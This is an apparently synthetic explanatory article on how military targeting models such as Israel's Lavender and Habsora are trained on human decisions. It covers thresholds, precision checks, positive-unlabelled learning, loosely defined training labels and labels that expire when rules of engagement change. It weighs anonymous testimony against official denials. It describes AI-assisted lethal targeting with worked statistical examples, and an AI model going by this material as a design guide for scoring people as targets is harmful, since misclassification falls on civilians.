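# Training Targeting Models on Human Decisions as Automation Replaces Those Decisions

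## How does a targeting model learn from human decisions?

A targeting model is software that scores or flags people, buildings or objects as possible targets for a human to consider. Engineers train it on many past cases and the answers people reached, rather than writing its rules themselves. An algorithm searches for a pattern that reproduces those answers and extends to new cases. Most public knowledge of such models concerns the US military's Maven Smart System and two systems the Israeli military has used in Gaza, Lavender for people and Habsora ("the Gospel") for buildings and other structures. The Israeli military disputes much of the reporting and specifically denies that its tools select targets by themselves.

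### From intelligence to a strike

Armed forces had procedures for choosing targets long before they had models to help, and the US version is public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes a six-phase cycle that runs from the commander's objectives through the strike to an assessment of its effects. An analyst nominates a target, such as a site or a person, and opens an electronic folder for the intelligence, operational details and legal information. Once the folder meets a set standard, the target moves to a list of candidates. Intelligence agencies may then vet it by verifying that it has the function the analyst ascribes to it. A board validates the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (orders on when, against whom and within what limits a unit may use force). Military lawyers advise throughout. Planners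 match the target to a weapon, the commander decides and assigns forces, a unit carries out the strike, and analysts assess the result.

Careful human judgment was already scarce in this scheme. Vetting is optional, and the doctrine advises against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity. Targets found during current operations may also go forward with less complete files than planned ones.

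The Israel Defense Forces describe a similar chain. In its public account of the two tools, the IDF (2024) states that a trained analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians in that case. The IDF also says that an analyst who receives a suggestion from Habsora must independently examine the basis for it. Outsiders can mostly only infer whether these rules are followed in practice. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the London defence institute RUSI, argued in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the number of air strikes made it unlikely that a military lawyer had examined each one rigorously. His argument does not rely on access to the process.

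### Features, labels, scores and thresholds

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive explainer by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, uses a fictional case to show how a model fits into such a chain. Christo, a 30-year-old man, lives in a town that a foreign military is watching. The military's software gives every resident a risk score from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to belong to the opposing army. Christo scores seven, which is the cut-off, and an analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating.

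Features are the measurable facts that go into the score. Christo's include the share of his online contacts who belong to the opposing army (about 20% on one platform and 30% on another), six phone calls to members in two weeks, and three trips near a base. A label is the answer attached to an example in the training or test data, in this case "member" or "not a member".

In a simple model, the algorithm gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features of a past case, and compares the total with the label a human gave. If the two disagree, it adjusts the weights slightly. After many rounds, the people labelled as members score high and the others score low, and the software can score people no analyst has looked at. Christo's score of seven therefore measures how closely he resembles people whom someone had already labelled as members. In *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into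 the system“* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Rainer Rehak and the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock, Rehak describes Lavender in much the same way, as converting a person's statistical likeness to a few known militants into a score from 1 to 100.

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a case goes forward as a possible target, before scores can be used to put anyone on a list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Christo's town has 1,000 adults and that an all-knowing observer can tell which 50 of them belong to the opposing army.

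| Cut-off score | People on the list | Members among them | Precision | Members missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 32 |
| 7 | 60 | 36 | 60% | 14 |
| 5 | 200 | 45 | 22.5% | 5 |

Precision is the share of recommended cases that are correct under a stated definition. Missed cases are true members whose scores fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more members but reduces precision, because a rapidly growing share of the people added are not members. Going from nine to seven adds 40 people, of whom 22 are not members. Going from seven to five adds another 140, of whom 131 are not members. All three rows use the same model with different thresholds. Human Rights Watch, in a question-and-answer document on Israel's digital tools, writes based on media reports that Israeli officers set this threshold for Lavender. Sylvia calls the threshold arguably the point at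 which human involvement matters most, since a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

Real armies have no all-knowing observer, so to estimate precision they need cases that were kept out of training and have trustworthy answers. People have to supply those answers too. Human labels are therefore used both to train the model and to test it, and the test will not reveal an error common to both sets. Precision also depends on how membership is defined. If a man who once drove a lorry for the opposing army counts as a member, precision goes up without any change in who is on the list.

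### Where human judgment enters the data

Analysts make the seed labels for the first version of a model before that model exists, so its output cannot have influenced their judgments, though these may still be wrong. The IDF writes that its tools rely on sources that analysts had already "gathered, assessed, and categorized". It thus acknowledges that people sorted information before the software used it, but it does not say that the categories served as training labels, and it describes Lavender as a database. The claim that Lavender learned from a set of known or suspected militants comes from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists, and from Human Rights Watch, which draws on an Israeli officer's lecture.

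Once a model is in use, engineers can store each recommendation that analysts and officers approve or reject as a newly labelled example. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, has done something like this. In February 2023 a Colonel Yoav, who headed data science and AI there, told a conference in Tel Aviv how the unit had searched for Hamas commanders during the fighting of May 2021. The Jerusalem Post reported that he described calculating features, ranking the results, setting thresholds and using "intelligence officers’ feedback to improve the algorithm". It is unclear from this remark whether "feedback" meant approvals, corrections or something else. He also spoke of updating the unit's systems 150 times in ten days, but he was talking about keeping overloaded platforms running, so this is weak evidence of 150 rounds of retraining (fitting a model again on data that include cases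 gathered since it was put to use).

Even if people can judge independently after seeing the machine's answer, their reactions are hard to use as training data because different stages of the targeting process involve different decisions. An analyst decides whether a man is a member of an armed group, while a commander decides whether to strike him at a particular time and place, given who is nearby. A commander who rejects a strike because of the neighbours has expressed no view on the man's membership. If the database records only "rejected", a later model may learn that people like him are civilians. An approval is also ambiguous, since it may reflect how valuable the target seemed as well as how sure anyone was of his membership.

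The last chance for human judgment comes after a strike, when someone records what it hit and whom it killed. Sylvia argues that these findings should be fed back into the models, which would otherwise repeat their errors indefinitely, and he saw no indication that the IDF was doing this. The Turkish state broadcaster reports a harsher allegation in TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi*, which summarizes Ben Daniel's (2026) investigation, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. According to this summary, the military recorded everyone whom the algorithm had flagged and a strike had killed as a "terrorist", which made it impossible to audit the system's mistakes. This is a second-hand report of a contested claim, but if it is accurate, labels drawn from those records would agree with the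 model whether or not it was right about the person killed.

### People, buildings and objects in images

How far anyone can check a label depends on the model's input. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a taxonomy of military systems, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another. They treat software that processes intelligence separately from software that nominates targets.

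Object detection is the easiest case. The US military's Project Maven began in 2017, and Just Security traces its Maven Smart System to the threat of car bombs and the need to comb through surveillance material. A training image may be labeled "truck" or "crate". A second analyst can check the label against the same frame, and a sharper picture will often settle a disagreement. Detectors still make mistakes in unfamiliar surroundings or poor light, but people can find many of those mistakes by looking at the images. Labels are harder to check when they go beyond what is visible to what it supposedly means. In the story about Christo, the software classes four figures loading a truck as "military-aged males" from their size and gait. That label is a guess at age and sex, and it doesn't establish whether they are fighters.

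Buildings don't move, which helps a model like Habsora, but their use can change and is rarely visible from above. Rehak describes Habsora as sorting buildings by use, from civilian to military, but stresses that much less is known about it than about Lavender. On 28 February 2026, US forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the strike killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. According to a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, targeting officials appear to have relied on outdated intelligence that did not clearly separate the school from the military compound next door. The commentary also notes that nobody has disclosed what part AI played. The strike is therefore evidence that a building's label can become outdated, which is a problem for people and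 models alike, but it does not establish that a model failed.

Membership of an armed group is the hardest thing to check because it often can't be observed directly. Analysts infer it from intercepted calls, contacts and informants, and a colleague who reviews the file sees the same evidence. A captured roster might settle some cases, but most cases will never have one. The features a model might use are also ambiguous. Human Rights Watch cites a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, a commander of Unit 8200, whose signs of suspicion include being in a chat group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. People in a bombarded territory change phones and addresses for other reasons too. Human Rights Watch also points out that the laws of war presume a person to be a civilian, whereas scoring every resident places everyone on a scale of suspicion from the start.

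### The puzzle

Commanders value these models because they reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Sariel's book promised relief from a "human bottleneck", meaning people's slowness in both finding and approving new targets (quoted in AllSides' excerpt of *'Lavender'*, 2024). Colonel Yoav spoke in a lecture of "breaking the human barrier", and his unit's methods helped produce 200 new targets in ten days, work that had at times taken almost a year. Yet in the same lecture he said that officers' feedback helped improve the algorithm. Each decision the software spares an analyst could have supplied a new label or a check on the software. The enemy also recruits, reorganises and changes its habits, so the seed labels become outdated. If a force lets its analysts stop deciding from the evidence, it will be left to train its models on old labels and on people's reactions to what the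 machine has already proposed.

### What kinds of source exist

How all these systems work is secret, and Wood and colleagues concede that they had to make educated guesses about the more secretive ones. The official statements are on the record and fairly precise about procedure, but they describe only what the rules require, and the IDF's account gives no training data, error rates or thresholds. The lecture and the book come from named insiders and predate the war that began in October 2023, so neither is a reply to the war's critics, but both men were making the case for their own technology. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* confirms the outline of the lecture. The lecture's link to Lavender is a judgment by Human Rights Watch, which believes that Yoav was describing either Lavender or another system built on the same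 technology.

Almost everything known about daily practice comes from anonymous testimony, mainly from the six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to Abraham (2024) for *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published by the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that the investigation's best-known figure, an error rate of about one in ten, is the officers' account of an internal check, not an independent audit. The documentary *NAZA*, which Abraham made with Rachel Szor, adds testimony from more unnamed soldiers. Diario TI's *Qué se sabe de la tecnología que Israel usa para elegir objetivos en Gaza* reports an objection from Shlomi Ben-Meir of the media-monitoring group CAMERA that nobody can identify these witnesses or match their claims to particular orders or strikes. He is right about that, but the same secrecy keeps outsiders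 from testing the military's denials.

Military documents occasionally leak, and they can show what data a force holds, but they contain little about who labelled the data or how. For example, Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* (2026) relays a Guardian report, based partly on leaked documents, that the military moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud for facial recognition.

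An armed force may sometimes lack a record of which strikes used AI. A US air strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in February 2024, and a senior American official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. When Airwars and The Independent investigated, a military spokesperson said the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. If that is so, engineers training a model on such strikes would have trouble separating the judgments people reached alone from those that began with a machine's output.

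## What is known about how Lavender's training labels were defined and checked?

Nobody outside the Israeli military has examined Lavender's training data. *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) cautions that outsiders do not know exactly what information the system uses, and that the reporting on it is limited and hard to verify. Colonel Yoav's lecture, the anonymous officers' testimony and the military's statements allow a fairly detailed reconstruction, but several of the most important details each come from a single person.

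### The reported procedure

The six officers who spoke to Abraham said engineers trained Lavender on information about people whom Israeli intelligence already regarded as operatives of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. By their account, the software then searched for these people's shared characteristics among Gaza's 2.3 million residents, most of whom were under Israeli surveillance, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100. Officers set the threshold for marking a person. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, about 1.6% of the population. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that number was the peak.

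In the interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, Rehak lists phone locations, communications, payments, movements and family ties among the sources of Lavender's features. Sariel, whose book describes a very similar "target machine", wrote that people choose the features at first and that the machine later finds its own. In such a design, analysts influence the scores mainly by choosing whom to list as a known operative.

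Yoav's lecture supports much of this outline. Abraham obtained footage and slides, which show a system that takes in data on existing Hamas operatives, learns their features and rates other Palestinians by their similarity to them. Ynetnews and Israel Defense also reported Yoav's claim that AI had helped find members of Hamas's rocket units, so that claim does not depend on Abraham's sources. The link to Lavender is less certain, because Yoav's tool was in use in 2021, whereas Abraham writes that the army developed Lavender to create human targets in the war that began in October 2023. Lavender may be a successor to Yoav's tool and may have been trained on a different list.

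Yoav's slides suggest that Lavender was trained on labels, as does the account of a source who worked with the data science team that trained it and complained about what its training data contained. The reports can also be read as describing a system without training labels. In *Expedient or Reckless*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott supposes that people wrote down the attributes of a Hamas member and the software simply found residents who had them, which would make Lavender a search tool with hand-written rules.

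### Learning from known members alone

Most classifiers learn from examples of both classes, here members and non-members. An intelligence service keeps lists of suspected members but has little reason to compile a list of confirmed civilians. Based on Yoav's presentation, Human Rights Watch identifies his solution to this problem as positive-unlabelled learning, and Rehak says that Lavender uses the same method. Known operatives are labelled as positives, and everyone else is left unlabelled, including both civilians and members not yet identified.

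Human Rights Watch puts the word "negative" in brackets after "unlabeled", but the two are different. If engineers treated every unlabelled person as a civilian, they would be teaching the software that undiscovered members are civilians. The usual remedy starts from an assumption: the labelled members are a random sample of all members. Every member, whatever his rank or habits, then had the same chance of being on the list. Call that chance *c*. If there are also no civilians on the list, then among people with any given profile

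share on the list = *c* × share who are members.

The force knows who is on its list, so the software can estimate the left-hand side from data. Dividing that estimate by *c* gives the share who are members, which the force wants to know.

Christo's fictional town has 1,000 adults and 50 members. If the force has ten of the members on its list, *c* is 10 out of 50, or 20%. If 20 residents share a certain profile and three of them are on the list, the share on the list is 15%. Dividing by 20% gives 75%, so about 15 of the 20 are probably members. But the force has to estimate *c*, so it needs to know roughly how many members there are in total. If it believed the town had 40 members, its estimate of *c* would be 25%, and the result for the same profile would be 60%.

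Dividing everyone's figure by the same number does not change their order. So if the random-sample assumption holds, a model that skips the correction can still rank people correctly, although the scores won't mean what they should. If the assumption fails, the ranking can also be wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the force has mostly watched commanders and the people around them, so six of the ten members it knows of come from that circle.

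| Profile | Adults | Members | On the list | Share on the list | Estimate after dividing by 20% | True share of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often in contact with commanders | 40 | 10 | 6 | 15% | 75% | 25% |
| Typical of junior fighters | 50 | 40 | 4 | 8% | 40% | 80% |

The model ranks the commanders' contacts first, although three quarters of them are not members, and ranks the junior fighters well below them. This error comes entirely from how people got onto the list, since every individual on it was identified correctly.

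Israel's list of known operatives probably had a bias of this kind. B. told Abraham that before the war "we didn't know who the junior operatives were", because Israel did not routinely track them. In earlier wars, the army had reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, and the list held only a few dozen. Yet most of the people Lavender marked were junior. A model that learned mainly from closely watched people and then searched for unwatched people would violate the random-sample assumption.

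This is an inference, and some evidence counts against it. The IDF uses captured enemy documents as a source, and a captured roster could name junior members whom nobody had been following. Engineers can also give under-represented members more weight if they know how the list was compiled. Whether Unit 8200 did so is not public. Human Rights Watch concludes that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" because the status of most people in the data is unconfirmed. That is too harsh on the method in general, which can work well when its assumption holds and someone can check the results. But Human Rights Watch is right that unconfirmed data make both conditions hard to meet in Gaza.

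### Who counted as a "Hamas operative"

The correction also requires everyone on the list to be a member. Abraham's source from the data science work said this was not the case, and that the team fed in data on employees of the Internal Security Ministry, which Hamas ran as part of Gaza's government. He did not regard these employees as militants. He said he was "bothered" that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers, who fight fires and rescue people from rubble.

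He also argued that training on ministry employees' communications should worry even someone who considered those employees legitimate targets, because it would make the software more likely to pick out civilians when it scored the general population. Suppose the positive examples consist of 900 fighters and 100 rescue workers, and one resident in a hundred phones an ambulance station every week. If fighters call as often as other residents, nine of the 900 call weekly, and the habit does not distinguish them from anyone else. But if all 100 rescue workers call weekly too, the habit appears in 109 of the 1,000 positive examples, about eleven times the rate among residents. The software will therefore raise the score of anyone who calls weekly, including nurses and relatives of the chronically ill.

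The source did not say how many such people were in the training data, so the size of the effect is unknown. Other testimony is consistent with his account but does not confirm it. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communication patterns resembled those of operatives. A model trained only on genuine fighters could make the same mistake, since a policeman in Gaza may well be in touch with members of Hamas. B. said that when the army defined an operative more broadly, Lavender began flagging civil defence personnel and police officers. His remark suggests that the definition affected whom Lavender flagged, though changing the definition also creates a separate problem for labels made under the old one.

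Another source said it was unclear who counted as an operative. He asked whether the term covered someone who received no salary from Hamas but helped it "with all sorts of things", or someone who had left the organisation. One source said minors had also been marked, because operatives were normally over 17 but this was "not a condition".

The IDF's own directive is considerably stricter. It allows attacks on members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and on people who take a direct part in hostilities. Being on the payroll of a government that Hamas runs meets neither condition. Human Rights Watch also worries about loose definitions because the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups" and detained people merely for belonging to such groups. It says definitions this broad would bias a model if engineers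 used them in training, but does not claim that these designations entered Lavender's data.

### The check of several hundred cases

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff took a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and checked them by hand. They found that it had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then gave staff sweeping approval to adopt the lists from Lavender, which until then had been an auxiliary tool. From that point, the officers said, nobody required them to find out why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. For junior targets, they only had to check that the person was male, which B. said took him 20 seconds.

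Checking a random sample is a reasonable way to estimate precision, and a few hundred cases are enough for a rough figure. If *p* is the share judged correct and *n* the number of cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 90% of 300 cases are judged correct, the margin is 3.4 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a true figure between 86.6% and 93.4%. At the same 90%, the margin would be 4.2 points with 200 cases and 2 points with 900.

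Ten percent of 37,000 would mean that Lavender had wrongly marked 3,700 people, or between about 2,400 and 5,000 given the margin of error for 300 cases. The number of people Israel killed by mistake could be different, because the force did not necessarily attack everyone Lavender had marked, and a strike on a house could kill many people Lavender had not marked.

The multiplication also assumes that the 90% applies to the whole list of 37,000, which is doubtful. A sample measures precision only at the threshold in use when staff drew it. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the number of people marked "changed all the time". Suppose, for illustration, that staff drew the sample when 20,000 people were above the threshold, and that officers later lowered it to take in another 17,000, of whom 60% were operatives. The first group would contain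 2,000 errors and the second 6,800, so almost a quarter of the full list would be wrong even though staff did the original check correctly. The army would have needed a new sample each time it moved the threshold to know the actual figure.

A bigger problem is that Abraham's article is inconsistent about what counts as correct. It first describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but later treats the other 10% as people who were not members of the military wing. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry is affiliated with Hamas in some sense but is not in its military wing, so he would count as a success by the first standard and an error by the second.

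Suppose that staff judged 270 of 300 identifications correct, or 90%, but that 45 of those 270 people were policemen or rescue workers whom both the engineers and the checkers counted as operatives. Only 225 of the identifications, or 75%, would be correct if the standard were membership of the military wing. Checking 3,000 cases would shrink the margin of error to about 1 percentage point, but the estimate would still be around 90%. Only checkers who used a stricter definition than the engineers could have found the difference.

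B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. If so, the labels caused fewer errors than the matching of phones to people. But B. could only count cases that looked like mistakes under the definition in use. He said it would be "a shame to waste bombs" on the civil defence workers and policemen, but he did not call them errors.

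The reported check also sampled only people whom Lavender had selected, so staff could learn nothing from it about the members Lavender had missed. Abraham's account does not describe what evidence the checkers used, or whether they had to reach their own view before they saw Lavender's. B. defended the approach, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He noted that everyone in the unit, himself included, had lost people on 7 October. His argument is serious, because grieving people also make mistakes. To test it, the army would have had to check the analysts' own selections in the same way, and there is no public figure for how often those were wrong.

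The officers' accounts do not fully agree on timing. One officer, E., said that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for no more than two weeks at the start of the war, and stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender just as the campaign it was needed for was ending. Another source said that the people marked by Lavender went into the tracking systems only after a few weeks, when Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. People in different units may have seen different things, but the disagreement makes it harder to say how many strikes relied on the 90% figure.

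### What has been added since

In May 2026, a month before he and Woodcock published *Automating civilian harm*, Rehak presented the paper's argument to a German data protection association, the Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz. According to the association's summary, *Bericht* (2026), he said the category "Hamas" could also include administrative employees and people with similar contacts and movements. He argued that misclassification is part of how such a system works, so the military cannot dismiss wrong targets as isolated lapses. His description fits any scoring system with a threshold, because whoever sets the threshold accepts some rate of error in advance.

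The summary also states that the score helps to separate "junior" from "senior" targets. This is puzzling, because likeness to known militants is different from importance within an organisation, and a model trained mainly on commanders could easily confuse the two. *AI as moral red herring in warfare* (Rehak, 2026) goes further and claims that the actual goal of such systems is to produce civilian harm. The evidence about the labels does not establish that, because it is compatible with an army that wanted many targets quickly and tolerated a known rate of error. Rehak bases his analysis on published investigations, interviews with whistleblowers and internal documents, and it overlaps with Abraham's reporting, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

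The testimony about Lavender in the documentary *NAZA* that has drawn attention adds little on who was in the training data or how staff checked the output. It concerns the surveillance behind Lavender and the strikes that followed. The film's 24 interviewees do include data scientists who built the air force's targeting algorithms, according to The Nation's *The Clarion Call of “NAZA”*. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports that the film-makers say they checked testimony against classified documents and interviewed more than 100 people familiar with the systems. Much of the film's reporting had already appeared in print, according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026).

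The number of interviewees is a poor guide to how well the film supports any one claim. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that they speak about different subjects, and mentions one who describes an AI system for identifying Hamas operatives. It also criticises the film for offering no independent verification and for not giving the military a chance to respond before release. The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza* reports the military's later response. The military "categorically rejects" the allegations and says that nobody can verify who the witnesses are or whether they served, and that "human personnel only" select and approve strikes.

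### The military's account, and how far it conflicts

The IDF first published its full account in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. In it, the IDF rejects as "completely false" the claims that its tools select targets autonomously and that it uses them to strike in breach of international law. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references several layers of existing intelligence about operatives of armed groups in Gaza. It says that it regularly updates the database and verifies the data. According to the IDF, Lavender is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and being listed in it is not enough to identify a person as someone the military may target.

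The IDF also says that its tools do not order strikes or create intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise obtain, and that they make analysts better informed and less prone to error. Its regulations do not permit any technology, however accurate, to identify targets in place of a human. In its 2024 reply to Abraham, the military also denied having a kill list of the kind his sources described or using AI to "incriminate" people, its term for establishing that someone is a target. It said an analyst had to examine every case independently.

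Some of the IDF's account fits with what the officers said. A database can hold a computed score next to each name, so Lavender can be both a database and the output of a model. In its account, the IDF neither confirms nor denies that residents have scores. A list of people with high scores is also not a list of *confirmed* operatives, however officers used it. Elliott argues that the military is describing how its tools and process are meant to work, while the officers are describing what happened under the pressure of the first weeks. He also cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the tools' output a very preliminary step. Mimran says that commanders and lawyers sometimes send proposed targets back.

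A former military lawyer named Cox objected to this reconciliation in a comment on Elliott's article. He wrote that unnamed sources may or may not be unbiased and well informed, and that scholars should treat reporting based on them with extreme caution. He thought it equally reasonable to conclude that the IDF had used the technology to improve its targeting and comply with the law. His caution is justified for claims that come from one person, such as the one about civil defence workers in the training data, but less so for the basic design, which Yoav described openly before the war.

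The officers and the IDF disagree about whether an analyst had to examine the evidence on each person. The officers say the army dropped this requirement for Lavender's junior targets about two weeks into the war, and the IDF says its rules require it. The IDF's account, which first appeared eight months after the war began, is in the present tense and refers to regulations "in force", so the army could have relaxed the rule in October 2023 and restored it later. The IDF has acknowledged no such change, and it rejects the officers' account as a whole.

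In its account, the IDF does not address the allegation about the training labels. Abraham's source is wrong if engineers applied the directive's definition when they compiled the list of known operatives, because they should then have left out rescue workers and ministry clerks who took no part in the fighting. If they used a looser definition, Lavender learned to recommend people whom an analyst following the directive would have had to reject.

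## What happens to old labels when the rules of engagement change?

A label such as "target" can be right when an analyst makes it and wrong a month later, even if the person labeled has done nothing different, because it combines three judgments. The factual judgment is about what the person does and for whom. The legal judgment is whether that makes him a member of an armed group, a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting, or neither. The policy judgment is whether this force currently chooses to attack such people, and how many civilians it will risk killing to do so. A new order can change the policy overnight without changing the facts or the law.

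### Fact, law and policy in one word

All three judgments appear in the Israeli military's descriptions of its procedure. The directive's test of membership or direct participation requires both a finding of fact and a legal standard. The IDF told the Guardian, in a reply about Lavender, that analysts must also check "additional restrictions stipulated in the IDF directives". The analyst therefore applies some policy before a commander sees the file. The commander then decides based on what the IDF calls "operational, policy, humanitarian, and legal considerations".

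The legal judgment is difficult because treaties protect civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities" but don't define direct participation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a non-binding definition after five meetings with legal experts, which its adviser Melzer (2009) set out in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. Melzer counts someone as a member of an armed group only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves direct participation. People who only recruit, train, finance or make propaganda for the group remain civilians. A civilian who occasionally joins in the fighting loses protection only for the duration of each act. To count as direct participation, an act must be likely to cause military harm or to harm protected people or objects,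 must cause that harm directly, and must be designed to do so in support of one side.

The main dispute is over how much of an armed group this definition leaves out. Melzer's standard treats a man who only cooks for an armed group as a civilian, but not a cook in a state's army. Critics say this gives irregular forces an unfair advantage. Krebsbach's *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) contrasts the ICRC's guidance with the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which takes a broader view of membership. Under the manual, someone who is part of a hostile group can be a target even if his own job isn't fighting.

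Lawyers also disagree about how long protection lapses. If a man farms by day and fights by night, he might regain his protection every morning, which is known as the "revolving door" problem. Experts at a meeting recorded by the ICRC (2008) argued both for and against a continuous loss of protection for people who repeatedly take part in hostilities. In a 2006 ruling that Melzer quotes, Israel's High Court held that a man who has made a terrorist organisation his "home" and commits a chain of hostile acts can still be targeted during the short rests between them. The court regarded such a man as a civilian who directly participates in hostilities, while Melzer's guidance could classify him as a member of an armed group. Two lawyers can therefore agree on what he did and on whether a force may attack him, but still put him in different legal categories.

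Kingsley's New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024), reports that after 7 October 2023 the Israeli definition of a military target included lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. Under the ICRC's guidance, a lookout who passes on tactical information may well be taking a direct part in hostilities, but a money changer who only handles funds is not. The money changer's label therefore depends on which legal standard is applied, and more intelligence about the money changer's work would not resolve the disagreement.

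### What changed in Gaza

In earlier wars in Gaza, the army bombed fighters in their homes only if they were senior commanders. According to Kingsley, the military leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October that let mid-ranking officers attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In previous conflicts, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. For other strikes, the limit was sometimes five civilian deaths and rarely ten or more. The officers who spoke to Abraham also say the army extended targeting to fighters of all ranks. One said they could kill up to 20 civilians alongside each junior operative, and another said up to 15.

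The limit then changed again, though accounts differ on how. B. said it was 15 in the first week, fell to five, and later rose again. Kingsley reports that the standard limit was 20 until 5 November, when officers began to need special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. By late January, they needed it for nearly all such strikes. The Times reporters reviewed dozens of military records and checked the content of the orders with officers, so their dates are better supported. Only B. reports the drop to five, and he may have been describing his own unit's limit. A report carried by the NZ Herald, based on more than a dozen interviews, also found that the military had significantly increased the number of civilian deaths it accepted.

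It is less clear whether the definition of an operative changed. B. told Abraham that it was broader at some times than at others, but he also said that the number of people marked depended on "where you set the bar", which could refer to the threshold. Lowering the threshold would not affect the validity of the training labels, but changing the definition would make some of them obsolete. Elliott relays an allegation that Unit 8200 "tweaked" Lavender's parameters in the first weeks, which fits either reading. Andersin, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, takes B. to mean that the category expanded. Her reading is more natural because B. spoke of how an operative "was defined", but it depends on one officer's choice of words.

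The military acknowledged to Kingsley that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October and said that its methods had always complied with the law. It told the Guardian that its legal policy on who is a lawful target "did not change during the course of the war". Both statements can be true if the military changed its rules within what it understood the law to allow, but labels that depended on the old rules would still have been out of date.

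The IDF also denies using a fixed allowance of civilian deaths. It says its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike, and do not permit strikes by category. Abraham's sources say the allowance applied to all suspected junior militants without any such assessment. This disagreement matters a great deal for judging whether the strikes were lawful, but much less for using strike decisions as labels. On either account, an approval depends partly on something unrelated to who the man is, whether that is the allowance in force that week or a commander's view of one house on one night.

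### What a refusal records

The table applies the reported rules to a hypothetical junior fighter who is at home with eight civilians. Analysts have identified him correctly, and the evidence about him never changes. The dates come from Kingsley, and the temporary limit of five civilians comes from B.'s account.

| Period | Reported rule | Could a mid-ranking officer approve the strike? |
|---|---|---|
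| Before 7 October 2023 | Only senior commanders attacked at home | No |
| From 7 October | Any rank, up to 20 civilians | Yes |
| During the lower limit B. described | Any rank, up to 5 civilians | No |
| From 5 November | Special permission needed above 10 civilians | Yes |

A database that kept only these answers would contain two positive and two negative labels for the same man. Under the lower limit, B. said, "if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it".

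Refusals could also reflect a shortage of bombs. Three of Abraham's sources said the army used only unguided bombs against junior operatives marked by Lavender. One said the army would not strike such a man in a high-rise, because that required a more expensive bomb designed to destroy a single floor. Another officer, C., said that when a strike fell through, "you immediately move on to the next target", since 36,000 more were waiting. People working at that pace have little reason to record why they dropped a case.

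Suppose 200 men are all junior fighters, half living in low houses and half in high-rises. Officers approve every strike on a low house and refuse every strike on a high-rise. If engineers store the refusals as "not a member", building type will predict the label perfectly, and the next model will learn to associate fighters with low houses. It will give low scores to fighters in high-rises and may raise the scores of civilians in low houses. Storing only the approvals would not solve the problem, because every positive example would still come from a low house. There is no public evidence that the Israeli military trained a model on refusals in this way, but a force that kept only the final decision could not avoid the error.

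### Labels that expire with a rule

Suppose a force has 1,000 positive labels. Analysts made 800 under a rule that covered only the armed wing of a group, and 200 under a later, wider rule that also covered money changers and policemen. All 200 of the later labels belong to people whom only the wider rule covered. If the force then returns to the narrow rule, those 200 labels, or 20% of the total, become wrong, although every fact in the files is still true.

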